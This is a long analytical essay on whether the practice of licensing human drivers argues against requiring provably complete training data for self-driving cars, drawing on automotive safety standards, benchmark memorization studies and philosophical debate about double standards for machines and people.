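# Human driver licensing as an argument against requiring complete training data for automated vehicles

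## Rare events, training data and the demand for completeness

One possible condition for allowing a self-driving vehicle on public roads with nobody at the wheel is proof that its training data covers every situation it will meet. According to the licensing argument, developers should not have to prove this, because governments license human drivers who have never met most of the dangers of the road. How much the argument achieves depends partly on whether anyone demands such proof, and the safety standards that car makers follow require something weaker.

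An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving, within stated conditions, with no human supervising. Robotaxis are the familiar example. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify, because a person still drives the car. The stated conditions, called the system's operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which its developers intend it to work. A company might restrict its cars to mapped city streets and keep them in the depot when it snows. The system then has fewer kinds of situation to handle, but even a mapped street in fine weather can have dogs, roadworks and luggage fallen from other cars.

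### Learning from examples

Programmers can write a rule for stopping at a red light, but nobody has written one that picks every pedestrian out of a stream of camera images, so developers collect examples and let an algorithm find the pattern. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic method, supervised learning. The training dataset pairs each input, such as an image, with the right answer, such as "pedestrian". The algorithm adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function until the function's outputs come as close as possible to the right answers. On the road, the function also produces answers for images that appear in no dataset. Generalization means acting correctly in situations that differ from those one learned from.

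Most of what a learned component does is determined by data rather than by written instructions, as in a conventional program. Delseny and colleagues, a group largely from aviation, rail and car companies, treat this as one of the main reasons machine learning is hard to certify. They also trace one of its built-in errors to the dataset. A training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, so the best function that the available data allows falls short of the best one that the chosen type of model could represent.

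Training data counts as safety evidence. An engineer can predict how a conventional brake controller will behave by reading its code and comparing it with a written specification. The code of a learned pedestrian detector reveals little, and there may be no specification to compare it with. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) estimates how these two problems affect the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods no longer apply, even if people can interpret the model. With a specification but an opaque model, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but nearly all of the testing methods still do. An assessor who can't use so many of the standard methods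 has good reason to ask what data the developers used to train the system, including which cities and weather it covers and how many children on scooters appear in it.

Salay and Czarnecki still do not accept a training set as a substitute for a specification, because a training set lists only some of the infinitely many cases a specification can cover. Dangerous cases are also likely to be scarce in the training set because they are scarce on the road.

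### The loose mattress

A rare event is a situation that a given driver may never have encountered and a dataset may not contain, though some such event occurs regularly across all traffic. EE Times' *When Your Teenage Robot Can Drive* (2019) gives the example of a highway driver who notices that the mattress strapped to the roof of the car ahead is working loose. People expect a human driver to anticipate the danger and change lanes or drop back. If the mattress is already in the air and the driver has no other option, the driver should run over it.

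A learned system would have to recognize the mattress as separate from the car underneath, predict that it may come off, and treat hitting something soft as less serious than a collision in the next lane. If its training data included thousands of roof loads that all stayed in place, the system could learn that roof loads are part of the car. Developers who hear of the problem can add filmed or simulated falling mattresses to the data. That will help with mattresses, but it may or may not help with a kayak, or with a ladder at night in the rain.

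A training dataset is complete if it covers every kind of situation relevant to safety in the operational design domain. Completeness would end this worry, but nobody can prove that a dataset has it. To look for gaps, a developer needs a list of every kind of situation. Any such list comes from past observation, and the kinds of situation that can occur are not fixed, so there may always be another that has not yet been recorded. More data will usually make the remaining gaps rarer, but no finite amount can show that none remain.

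### What the standards require

A regulator who required proof of completeness would therefore approve nothing. Four documents, three from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and one from the American standards body UL, show what the industry's own standards require instead. All four are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

**ISO 26262** covers faults, such as a dead sensor or a software bug that sends the wrong command to the brakes. The current edition dates from 2018. Its successor was at the working-draft stage in March 2026, and Omnex (2026), a consultancy, gives the second quarter of 2028 as the planned publication date. The other standards borrow much of their vocabulary from ISO 26262, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines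 the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in context. Developers list the hazards, grade each by its severity, exposure to it and how far a driver could control it, and then reduce the risk with a rigour that matches the grade. The standard does not aim for zero risk. The risk that remains once the safety measures are in place is called residual risk, and whether it is acceptable is a separate judgment.

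ISO 26262 demands a kind of completeness in specifications. Salay and Czarnecki read its whole development process as assuming that engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements, so that they can check each stage of the work against the one before. The standard has no requirements specific to training data. Their analysis appeared a few months before the 2018 edition, but the gap remained after that edition, and ISO's later document on artificial intelligence includes an annex on what ISO 26262 lacks for machine learning.

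A second limit is that, as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is itself safe and deals with departures from it. If a car's sensors and processors all work perfectly but it classifies the loose mattress as part of the vehicle ahead, it has no fault of the kind ISO 26262 addresses.

ISO 21448, the standard just quoted, covers that car. Engineers call it SOTIF, from the initials of its title. The 2022 edition is current, and ISO had a revision at working-draft stage in July 2026. The standard applies to every level of driving automation from 1, where the system helps with steering or speed, to 5, where it drives anywhere without a human. It addresses functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in what the system can do that lead to dangerous behaviour under some triggering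 condition. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. The car tracked the front half of the bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. Their account mentions no broken part, and in SOTIF terms the articulated bus would be the triggering condition.

SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. A falling mattress is a known hazardous scenario once someone on the team has thought of it, and the team can then test for it. Until then it is an unknown hazardous scenario, a category the standard covers in a separate clause. According to the summary of the standard in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), developers search for these scenarios with exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. The tests must achieve "sufficient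 coverage of the relevant scenario space", and the results must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a criterion fixed in advance. After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles, partly to check its estimate of the risk.

So ISO 21448 calls for sufficient coverage with acceptable residual risk. Koopman and Widen still see in it a presumption that developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. This is a much weaker standard than completeness, but someone still has to decide what is enough.

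The standard offers several criteria for acceptable risk. A developer may reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, show that the new system is at least as good as the one it replaces, show that it prevents more harm than it causes (a positive risk balance), or compare its risk with the lowest death rate that people already face. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), these principles together ensure that residual risk is no greater than that of a competent human driver or of the existing system. This slightly overstates their effect, since the first weighs risk against the effort of reducing it and need not involve a comparison with a human, but the standard does already allow such a comparison.

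An annex to ISO 21448 gives an example for automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking needlessly. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation. The system passes if it brakes needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between those collisions is B = M/A, where M is the distance all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The annex treats needless braking as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant rate. If the true rate were one event per distance B, the chance of driving a distance τ without any event would be e^(−τ/B), which falls below 5 per cent once τ passes about 3B. A test of that length without needless braking is therefore decent evidence that the true rate is lower.

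Finite driving can thus support a claim about a rate, provided that the assumptions hold, but it can never establish completeness. For automated driving systems, the worst outcomes are so rare that the required distance exceeds any practical test programme. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways of shortening that distance and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also report that there is no general agreement on how much testing is required, so deciding what is "sufficient" takes a good deal of judgment.

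**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, deals most directly with training data. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full ISO standard, and its first edition, published in December 2024, is current. It extends the two earlier standards to the parts of a vehicle that use artificial intelligence. It doesn't specify how much data is enough, such as a number of hours of rain or a number of cyclists. Its introduction calls it "not possible" to set detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low residual risk, because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. The specification concentrates on how a developer can build an assurance argument for a particular project.

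That document has a full clause on data that runs from safety analysis of the dataset through requirements and design to verification, validation and later maintenance. An abstract that ISO issued for the draft listed data quality and completeness among the topics. However, as in the older standards, the final claim of the safety argument is the absence of unreasonable risk. Completeness therefore probably means completeness relative to requirements that the developers have derived themselves. A team might decide that its dataset needs examples of roof loads by day and by night, and then check that it has them. The team can finish that check, but it may still have missed something it should have required.

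**UL 4600** is the only one of the four written specifically for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The latest edition, the third, dates from March 2023. It centers on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL (2023) lists incomplete and biased training data among the problems whose effects the developer must address. It also includes long lists of prompts, which are topics the developer must consider, and states that the lists are not exhaustive.

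UL states that the developer need not show full service in every situation, only argue that the risk is acceptable despite the gaps. In one of its examples, a developer excludes snow from the operational design domain, but a car can still meet unforecast snow. The developer then has to show in the safety case that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and that snow is so rare in that place that the occasional stopped car is an acceptable risk. The developer can make that argument without extensive training data on snow.

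The developer also largely chooses the evidence. To support a claim that a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough, the developer must provide at least the rates of missed and phantom objects, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the voting draft of the standard. An independent assessor then audits the safety case. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a principal contributor to the text describes this audit as mainly a check that the safety case is complete and traceable. Koopman and Widen point out that this leaves developers considerable latitude, since whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means in it.

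A developer could satisfy all four documents without claiming that the training data is complete. The developer does need to reach a level of risk that other people will accept, but the standards give little help in setting it. UL leaves the question of what risk society finds acceptable outside its scope, and ISO 21448 offers a choice of principles. Societies settled this question in practice for human drivers long ago. A learner passes a short test that does not cover rare events such as a mattress on the road, and the state issues a licence. If nobody can prove that training data is complete, can we use the practice of licensing humans to decide what to require instead?

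## The argument from human licensing, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the licensing argument runs as follows:

1. Governments license human drivers who have never met most rare events.
2. Governments are right to do this.
3. Automated driving systems resemble human drivers in the respects that make it right.
4. So developers of automated driving systems need not prove that their training data is complete.

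Hardly anyone would dispute step 1. Most people also accept step 2, but they can do so for two different reasons. They may think that new drivers cope well with things they have never seen. Or they may think that new drivers are a danger society has to accept, because people need to get to work and no examiner could test every learner on floods, burst tyres and cattle on the road. The choice of reason affects step 3. If new drivers' ability justifies licensing them, a machine needs a comparable ability. If the justification is necessity, a company that installs the same software in thousands of cars can't easily rely on it, because the company can test that software for far longer than an examiner spends with a teenager.

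The argument depends mostly on step 3. Steps 1 and 2 refute the general rule that nobody may drive without having met every kind of danger, but they do not refute a rule that applies only to machines. Someone who wants such a rule will say that machines lack whatever makes this exposure unnecessary for people.

### A Miami driver in a blizzard

For a clear example of step 1, suppose a driver who learned in Miami and has never seen snow rents a car in Buffalo in January. An ordinary Florida licence has no exclusion for snow, so the driver may lawfully head into a blizzard unless the authorities have closed the road.

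The example supports step 2 less well. Most people would advise this driver to stay in the hotel. The law lets the driver decide, on the assumption that someone who feels the wheels slide will slow down or stop, especially since they could be hurt in a crash. If most drivers do, their caution helps to justify the licence, and a machine would need the same caution. If most don't, licensing is lax, and lawmakers could require snow training for people just as consistently as they could excuse machines from it.

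It is also doubtful that a machine without experience of snow is in the same position as the driver. American states give young people full licences in stages, on the theory that easy driving prepares them for hard driving. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, deny that this works for machines. Practice in daylight does not help a car whose sensors fail in the dark, and in their view a car either has the hardware and software for a situation or does not. If that were true of every situation, step 3 would fail, because the machine could never apply what it learned in one kind of situation to another.

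But Sivak and Schoettle limit the claim to situations that call for different hardware or software. Snow on a sensor is such a situation, though an unfamiliar bicycle isn't necessarily one. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the British company Wayve, uses bicycles as an example of what a learned driving system has to handle. Road bikes, cargo bikes and electric bikes differ in looks and speed, but all of them use cycle lanes, so a system that has learned what they share doesn't need to learn each type from scratch. The paper lists this kind of generalization among the field's open challenges.

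A regulator can also forbid an automated car to drive in snow, which an ordinary licence does not do for the Miami driver. Sivak and Schoettle suggest a provisional licence that excludes snow and night driving until an updated car passes a further test. An operational design domain has much the same effect, but the car must still be able to stop safely when it meets excluded conditions, as in UL's example of unforecast snow. Hawke and colleagues want a learned driving system, whenever no decision is clear, to hand control to a simpler system that stops the car. For that to work in a blizzard, the car would have to detect a kind of trouble it had never met in training, just as the Miami driver would.

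### Three conclusions from one comparison

People use the comparison with human drivers to argue that complete training data is unnecessary, that passing a driving test is enough, or that a good crash record can replace complete data. Only the first claim appears in step 4, and the other two need further premises.

Ivan Gavran's essay *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* presents the driving test as a paradox. Gavran describes a human candidate who sits a written exam, drives around the area for about an hour and then counts as fully autonomous. Current AI systems would pass easily, yet people still doubt them. Gavran answers that we trust the candidate both for passing and for being human. People are predictable enough for an examiner to extrapolate from an hour's driving, and the law restricts them when failing eyesight or alcohol makes them less predictable.

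Others do think the test is enough. In a post that predates his *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), the safety engineer Philip Koopman complained of having read "yet another argument" that a road test good enough for a 16-year-old is good enough for a machine. The blog essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* also mentions that teenagers drive alone after a "ridiculously simple test", but only to put into perspective the risk of testing robotaxis with a human supervisor on board.

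For a driving test to be enough, a pass has to tell the examiner as much about a machine as it does about a person. Part of this condition is what psychologists call measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply the idea to language models that take personality and intelligence tests, but the definition carries over to cars. Let X be the test result, ξ the trait that the test should measure, and g a group of test-takers. The test is invariant for that group if

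F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y of the trait, where F is the cumulative distribution function. In words, members of the group get the same spread of results as everyone else with the same amount of the trait. On a road test the trait would be the ability to cope with traffic, including traffic that does not turn up during the test, and the group would be machines. Sühr and colleagues hold that researchers must check for invariance before they compare scores across groups.

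Invariance would still not be enough, because an examiner also relies on how common the ability is among the candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of human candidates can cope with unfamiliar situations, and that the test passes 90 per cent of those who can and 30 per cent of those who can't. By Bayes's rule, the probability that someone who passes can cope is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.03), or about 96 per cent. If the pass rates are the same for machines but only 20 per cent of designs can cope, the probability after a pass is about 43 per cent. If the incapable designs also pass 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because their developers tuned them to the test, a pass carries no information and the probability stays at 20 per cent.

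Real driving tests depend heavily on such background assumptions. When Sivak and Schoettle wrote, no American state tested whether candidates could recognize visual patterns such as a downed power line or a flooded road, "presumably because all humans are skilled in that area". Scientific American argues that tests for self-driving cars should be more rigorous than those for people because nobody can rely on a machine to have instinct, reflexes or a wish to survive.

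Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), argues from crash records. GHSA represents state highway safety offices in the United States. Adkins was responding to research that found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he says that people have expected automated vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting human driving that kills more than 36,000 people a year in the United States. He argues that the standard should be "progress, not perfection", and that the evidence should be consistent data from millions of miles rather than one viral video.

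The statement mentions neither licences nor training data, and the practice of licensing gives it little support. A state licenses learners who have no record of driving alone. The closer human precedent comes after licensing, when insurers raise premiums and courts take licences away. Anyone who substitutes a crash record for complete training data must assume that there are enough recorded miles, that they resemble future miles, including rare events, and that the software now on the road is close enough to the software that produced the record. Even if those assumptions hold, a record of driverless miles can't justify the first driverless trip, because no such record exists yet.

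Hawke and colleagues also expect safety arguments to draw on a large body of empirical evidence, and they cite medicine as a precedent but make no comparison with licensing. They deny that safety requirements rule out learned driving, but they don't rely on mileage alone. They also want engineers to verify and validate the whole system, and to add interpretable back-up methods that prevent specific kinds of harm. They call it an open question whether developers can quickly revalidate a learned driver after changing it. Because developers keep changing the software, this is a weak point in any argument from past miles.

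### A machine that memorizes the route

A machine might pass the driving test by remembering the examiner's route after driving it hundreds of times. Human learners rehearse local test routes too, but even those who know every turn still have to look out for cyclists. It might seem that a machine would also have to do this to pass.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tried something close to this on NAVSIM, a benchmark that asks a driving model to plan the next four seconds from a recorded scene. They replaced the model's camera input with memories stored from earlier drives at the same place. The model still received the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command, but no information about the traffic in front of it. It scored 91.1, against 93.7 for the same design with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. In most of the stops they examined at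 red lights or before crosswalks, the car was already braking when the clip began, and the remembered road layout was enough for the model to continue braking.

On Bench2Drive, a longer and busier test that uses simulated routes full of encounters with other traffic, the blind driver completed 9.5 per cent of the routes, against 30.5 per cent with cameras. A road test in real traffic is more like Bench2Drive than like a four-second clip, so a machine driving purely from memory would probably fail. But a machine that relied on memory for part of the task could still appear more capable than it is.

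Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured that effect in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. In the original NAVSIM, 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They re-split the data so that training and test places no longer overlapped, trained the same models on both versions, and compared them on scenes in neither training set. Without the overlap, the three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, and a baseline without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For the worst-affected model, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot and 0.7 elsewhere. Some of the models that had trained nearby also predicted stretches of road not visible to any camera.

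The two groups disagree about how much this matters. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of one camera-based model, and its score in Pittsburgh rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. They concluded that memorized places were unlikely to explain high scores. Poh and colleagues also held out Pittsburgh, but with two other models, whose scores there fell by about 11 points. The scenes differed too, since Löwens and colleagues partly used artificial re-renderings, while Poh and colleagues used real recordings. The real recordings seem the better guide to how a car would perform if an examiner tested it on a street from its training data.

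Nevada's first official test of a self-driving car, in May 2012, had some of the same weaknesses. Harris reports in *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, using state records, that Google had mapped the area, chosen the 22-kilometre route and set limits on the road and weather conditions. The route had no roundabouts. Google's engineers took control twice, once at roadworks that partly blocked the road, and the car still passed. The licence it earned was only for testing, so the stakes were lower than for a robotaxi.

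The memorizing machine is a counterexample to the claim that a driving test is enough, but it does not undermine step 4. A proof that the training data is complete would not rule out such a machine either, since it could memorize a complete dataset and still fail on a new instance of a familiar kind. Koopman and Michael Wagner, in a 2018 paper summarized on Koopman's blog, recommend building learned systems so that engineers can observe intermediate stages, which would help ensure that a car passes "the right tests for the right reason".

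### One standard or two?

Adkins complains that people excuse in humans what they forbid in machines. The philosophers Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make a similar argument about explanations in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They argue that nobody can say exactly why a judge or a loan officer reached a decision, which is the same objection critics raise against neural networks. People give reasons, often sincerely, that don't match what went on in their heads. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines should have to give the kind of reasons people give, and that demanding more could keep useful systems out of the fields that need them most.

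Training data is a parallel case, since no human driver could show that their training was complete either. But their view supports developers less than one might expect. They hold that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who is deciding. They distinguish accreditation, which checks qualifications as a driving test does, from performance auditing, which checks results over time. They consider accreditation the weaker check, and where the stakes are high they recommend auditing together with certification. By that reasoning, a robotaxi company would need both a test and a monitored record. They also accept a stricter standard for machines wherever machines could be much better than people, as many developers promise theirs will be.

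Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for algorithms and people. One of their examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's stability software relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. Investigators most need to know that a different design would have tolerated the bad signal, and an explanation that the software "believed" the plane was climbing leaves this out. People can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain's wiring. This makes them more responsible for what the algorithm does, and Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people should by default hold it to a higher standard.

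Training data is part of an automated vehicle's design in the sense that a developer can inspect it and add to it, whereas a licensing authority cannot change a learner's past experience. This seems to me the best reason for asking developers more about their data than examiners ask learners about their experience. It doesn't justify requiring complete data, though, because Günther and Kasirzadeh ask only for as much transparency as is feasible at reasonable cost, and no developer can prove that its data is complete.

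In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill denies that there are two standards. He grants that people are as opaque as machines but argues that people's hidden processes are stable, much the same from person to person, and reasonably safe, while those of AI systems vary with their data, design and goals, and change fast. If a new kind of human were equally varied and unpredictable, we should not trust them with our decisions either. Gavran gives essentially the same answer to the paradox of the driving test, and both answers count against step 3. However, Hill allows that the difference might disappear if there were a single kind of AI that changed slowly and that people had watched for a long time. An automated driving system with a long record and few changes would come closer to meeting those conditions than one whose developer replaces the software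 every month.

### Does anyone demand completeness?

The most awkward objection to the licensing argument is that it refutes a position hardly anyone holds. Even critics of the comparison may already accept step 4. The industry's safety standards require residual risk to be acceptable but do not require complete data. Koopman, who rejects the driving test as sufficient evidence, also says that no set of tests can cover everything and that "life-critical" does not mean perfect.

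Its defenders can reply that reviewers may press for completeness in practice, whatever the standards require. An assessor who has to judge whether coverage is "sufficient" can always think of one more roof load, and the word doesn't define a stopping point. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The closest example in the licensing literature is Sivak and Schoettle's case for a test that would allow vehicles to operate "in all driving situations". They propose that test for an unrestricted licence, offer a restricted one as an alternative, and are discussing what the car can do, not what its dataset contains.

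A public body can knowingly set a standard that a technology can't yet meet, as one did for explanations of AI decisions. Zerilli and colleagues quote a House of Lords committee that in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Adkins's charge that people expect flawless machines, however, is about public attitudes, and the statement includes no example of a regulator who refused a permit on those grounds.

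Some evidence supports the opposite view. Before the Nevada test, the head of the state's motor vehicle department wrote to colleagues that they could not fail an applicant over a roundabout if the applicant said the vehicle couldn't handle one yet. In Fortune (2024), the engineer Henry Liu proposed a basic driving test for automated vehicles, partly because the United States still let companies certify themselves while Europe and China already had third-party tests. He argued that any company confident enough to deploy at scale should find a basic test easy.

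The licensing argument is most useful against an assessor who keeps asking for training data on one more kind of situation. A developer can point out that nobody asks this of a sixteen-year-old applying for a license. The assessor can answer that the examiner already knows a good deal about sixteen-year-olds, including much that the test never checks.

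## What a driving licence certifies, and whether a machine can earn one

An examiner can judge only part of a sixteen-year-old's fitness to drive by watching the driving test. Licensing also depends on rules about who may take the test and what happens to people who drive badly afterwards. Britain relies mostly on the tests. California also makes teenagers practise for a set number of hours and restricts their driving for a year after they pass.

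### Half an hour on ordinary roads

Most British learners can take the theory test from their seventeenth birthday. According to the government's guide, *Theory test*, they have 57 minutes for 50 multiple-choice questions and need 43 correct answers. In the hazard perception test that follows, candidates watch 14 video clips of everyday road scenes and click a mouse when they notice a developing hazard, meaning anything that would make a driver change speed or direction. A parked car becomes a developing hazard when its indicator flashes and it starts to pull out. Each of the 15 hazards is worth up to five points, with more for an earlier click, and the pass mark is 44 out of 75. A candidate who responds at once to nine hazards and misses the other six would pass with 45.

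The road test lasts about 35 minutes. The candidate reads a number plate from 20 metres, answers two questions about vehicle safety, does a parking or reversing exercise, and drives in ordinary traffic, mostly following a satnav or road signs. The examiner may also ask for an emergency stop. Under the rules in *Driving test*, the companion guide, the route never includes a motorway, and examiners do not hold tests on icy roads or in floods, thick fog or high winds. Candidates fail if they make one serious or dangerous fault, or more than 15 minor ones. Ready to Pass, a government campaign, reports that candidates failed 48 of every 100 tests in June 2026. Those who pass can start driving immediately, and their licence allows them to drive on a motorway in fog.

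California's knowledge test allows no more than eight wrong answers, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Instruction Permit Requirements*. On the road, the examiner scores turns, lane changes, intersections, reversing and driving in a straight line. California DMV's *Driving Test Criteria* also lists critical errors that result in failure, such as hitting something avoidable, not pulling over for an emergency vehicle, or forcing another driver to swerve. Freeway driving appears only in supplemental tests. Before setting off, the candidate has to point out the wipers, defroster and headlights, according to the printed edition, California DMV's *Driving Test Criteria* (2017). Apart from this, the test hardly covers bad weather unless it rains.

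The examiners' main concern is to treat everyone alike. When the California DMV evaluated an earlier version of this test, which it had developed under a programme begun in 1990, it listed among the improvements that examiners scored set manoeuvres only at preplanned places and times. This makes results comparable, but unexpected events cannot be planned in the same way. A candidate may still fail because of one, for instance if the examiner has to shout "stop", but most candidates will not meet one.

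Some of the criteria make sense only for people. A Californian examiner checks whether the candidate looks over a shoulder, because a person who has not looked cannot have seen a cyclist in the blind spot. A robotaxi with cameras on every side can see without turning, but its software may fail to respond to a cyclist that the cameras record. The examiner could judge the car by its reactions alone, though only if a cyclist appeared during the test.

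### Age, practice and consequences

The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* sets the minimum age at 15½ for an instruction permit and 16 for a licence. Before taking the road test, a learner under 18 must hold the permit for at least six months, complete driver education and professional training, and practise for at least 50 hours, ten of them at night, with a licensed driver aged 25 or over. A parent or guardian must sign the application and accept financial responsibility, and can later cancel the licence.

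The new licence is provisional. For the first year the teenager may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., or carry passengers under 20, unless an older licensed driver comes along, with exceptions for work, school, illness and family. This system, called graduated licensing, resembles an operational design domain because it first limits people to driving where the risk is lowest. But the restrictions end with time, and no examiner checks whether the driver has improved at night. Someone who waits until 18 to apply avoids both the restrictions and the 50 hours. Britain has no minimum number of lessons at any age and no night-time restriction.

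Other rules apply after licensing. Drivers must carry insurance, and insurers charge young drivers more. Courts can make a careless driver pay damages, or can take away the driver's licence. In Britain, a driver who collects six penalty points within two years of first passing loses the licence and has to pass the theory and practical tests again. Britain also requires some drivers returning from a ban to take an extended road test of about 65 minutes.

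Much of this carries over to companies. A robotaxi operator can buy insurance, pay damages and lose its permit. It can also give its software far more than 50 hours of supervised practice by putting a human safety driver behind the wheel. But the threat of punishment works differently. A teenager who fears a fine or an injury can slow down on seeing ice, while a company that fears a lawsuit has to act months earlier, when its engineers decide how the car will respond to ice. The engineers can prepare the car only for dangers they have thought of or that are covered by some general form of caution they have built in.

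### How risky new drivers are

Koopman notes that even with these safeguards, very young drivers have historically crashed more than most. In response, American society has adjusted the rules for them every few years but still lets them drive.

California's provisional licence is a compromise of this kind. It restricts late-night driving and young passengers, which implies that the state considers new drivers less safe than experienced ones. It still lets them drive alone, so the state accepts some extra risk.

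The restrictions in graduated licensing could reduce teenage crashes without making anyone a better driver, for example by keeping teenagers off the road at night. A fall in crashes would therefore not be enough to show that easy driving had prepared them for hard driving.

This makes it hard to justify licensing new drivers on their ability alone. Part of the justification must be necessity, since people learn to drive alone only by driving alone. An automated driving system improves with time on the road only if its developer uses what happened there to change the software, and the developer can do much of that with a safety driver on board. Teenagers' high crash rate is therefore a weak justification for a high crash rate in a newly released robotaxi.

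### The skilled twelve-year-old

Koopman, who first published his objection to driving tests for machines in 2016, argues that the test is only half of what a licence requires. No American state would license a twelve-year-old who handles a car superbly and knows every traffic rule, and Koopman knows of none that would issue even a learner's permit. A sixteen-year-old who drives no better can have both. Koopman attributes the difference to maturity, by which he means the ability to recognize that something is wrong, avoid dangerous situations, improvise when necessary and allow for other people's bad driving.

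In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)*, Koopman treated the birth certificate as an overlooked part of the driving test. It establishes that the candidate is a human of a certain age, so the examiner can assume abilities that nobody measures, such as becoming more careful when a situation is unclear. Road tests leave out skids, burst tyres and failed brakes because a reasonably mature person will probably think of something sensible to do. Koopman saw no way to establish that a car has these abilities, and he considered machine learning notoriously bad at recognizing when it faces a situation it can't handle.

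The example shows that a road test is not enough even for people. But judgement may not be the only reason for the age limit. Twelve-year-olds are also small, and courts do not hold them responsible as they would an adult. California requires a parent to accept financial responsibility even for a sixteen-year-old. The age limit is therefore partly about whether the driver can be held responsible. A company can take on that responsibility in the driver's place, but judgement is harder to replace.

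Koopman's objection requires only that nearly all sixteen-year-olds have some minimum of judgement, which a machine might lack even if it drove the test route better than any of them. One might infer from how often sixteen-year-olds crash that their judgement is poor too, but they could still have that minimum. Koopman himself admits that age is an imperfect guide to maturity and that nobody drives very well without experience.

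Supporters of automated vehicles answer that machines don't drink or text, and that a whole fleet can learn from what one car encounters. Koopman accepts that this could make driving safer but denies that it settles the matter, because a driver who never makes a foolish choice may still not know how to handle an unusual situation.

Koopman wants rigorous engineering in place of an age requirement. Engineers design an aircraft to be safe, then use test flights to check that their process worked, not as the sole basis for certifying it. Koopman would require an argument of this kind before a car gets the equivalent of a learner's permit, let alone a full licence, and he names ISO 26262 as an example of the standards developers should follow.

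Like age, rigour is indirect evidence. It shows that a team looked for hazards and dealt with those it found, but not that the car will behave sensibly behind a loose mattress. It is also hardest to show for the learned parts of a car, where many ISO 26262 methods don't apply. Requiring rigour doesn't mean requiring complete training data. A careful team would explain how it chose its data, how it searched for gaps and what the car does when it meets a gap the team missed.

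### A licence with conditions

Several people have proposed tests for machines. According to Degroat's (2015) summary in *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, Sivak and Schoettle did so partly because manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will vary on the road as people do. They also worried about snow and hazards that a car might not recognize, such as flooded roads. They said most human tests cover eyesight, knowledge of the rules and the physical skill of driving.

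None of those three is maturity, so a test modelled on them would not answer Koopman's objection. Their provisional licence does more to answer it. It could exclude night driving and snow, which would reduce how much judgement the car needs by keeping it out of some conditions it is not ready for. It is also stricter than the human version, because a Californian teenager gains the right to drive at night by waiting, whereas an updated car would have to pass another test.

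But exclusions work only for conditions that someone can name in advance. A ban on driving in snow is easy to write and fairly easy to enforce, but nobody can write a useful ban on strange events in daylight, which are mostly what concerns Koopman. Sivak and Schoettle reject graduated licensing in its usual form because, they argue, a car either has the hardware and software for a situation or does not. Their reasoning makes the difficulty worse. If experience in one situation never helped in another, the examiner would have to test every situation separately, and the demand for complete training data would become a demand for complete test scenarios.

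### Trials like those for medicines

Srikanth Saripalli, who develops autonomous shuttles, proposed in 2018 that regulators should treat driving software as they treat medicines. He writes in Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test* that drug regulators want to know whether patients get better and what side effects they suffer, and can approve a drug without knowing exactly how it works. A regulator could likewise test human drivers and a car's software in the same scenarios, over many trials, and certify the car if it did at least as well as the humans. Developers would repeat the trials for software updates.

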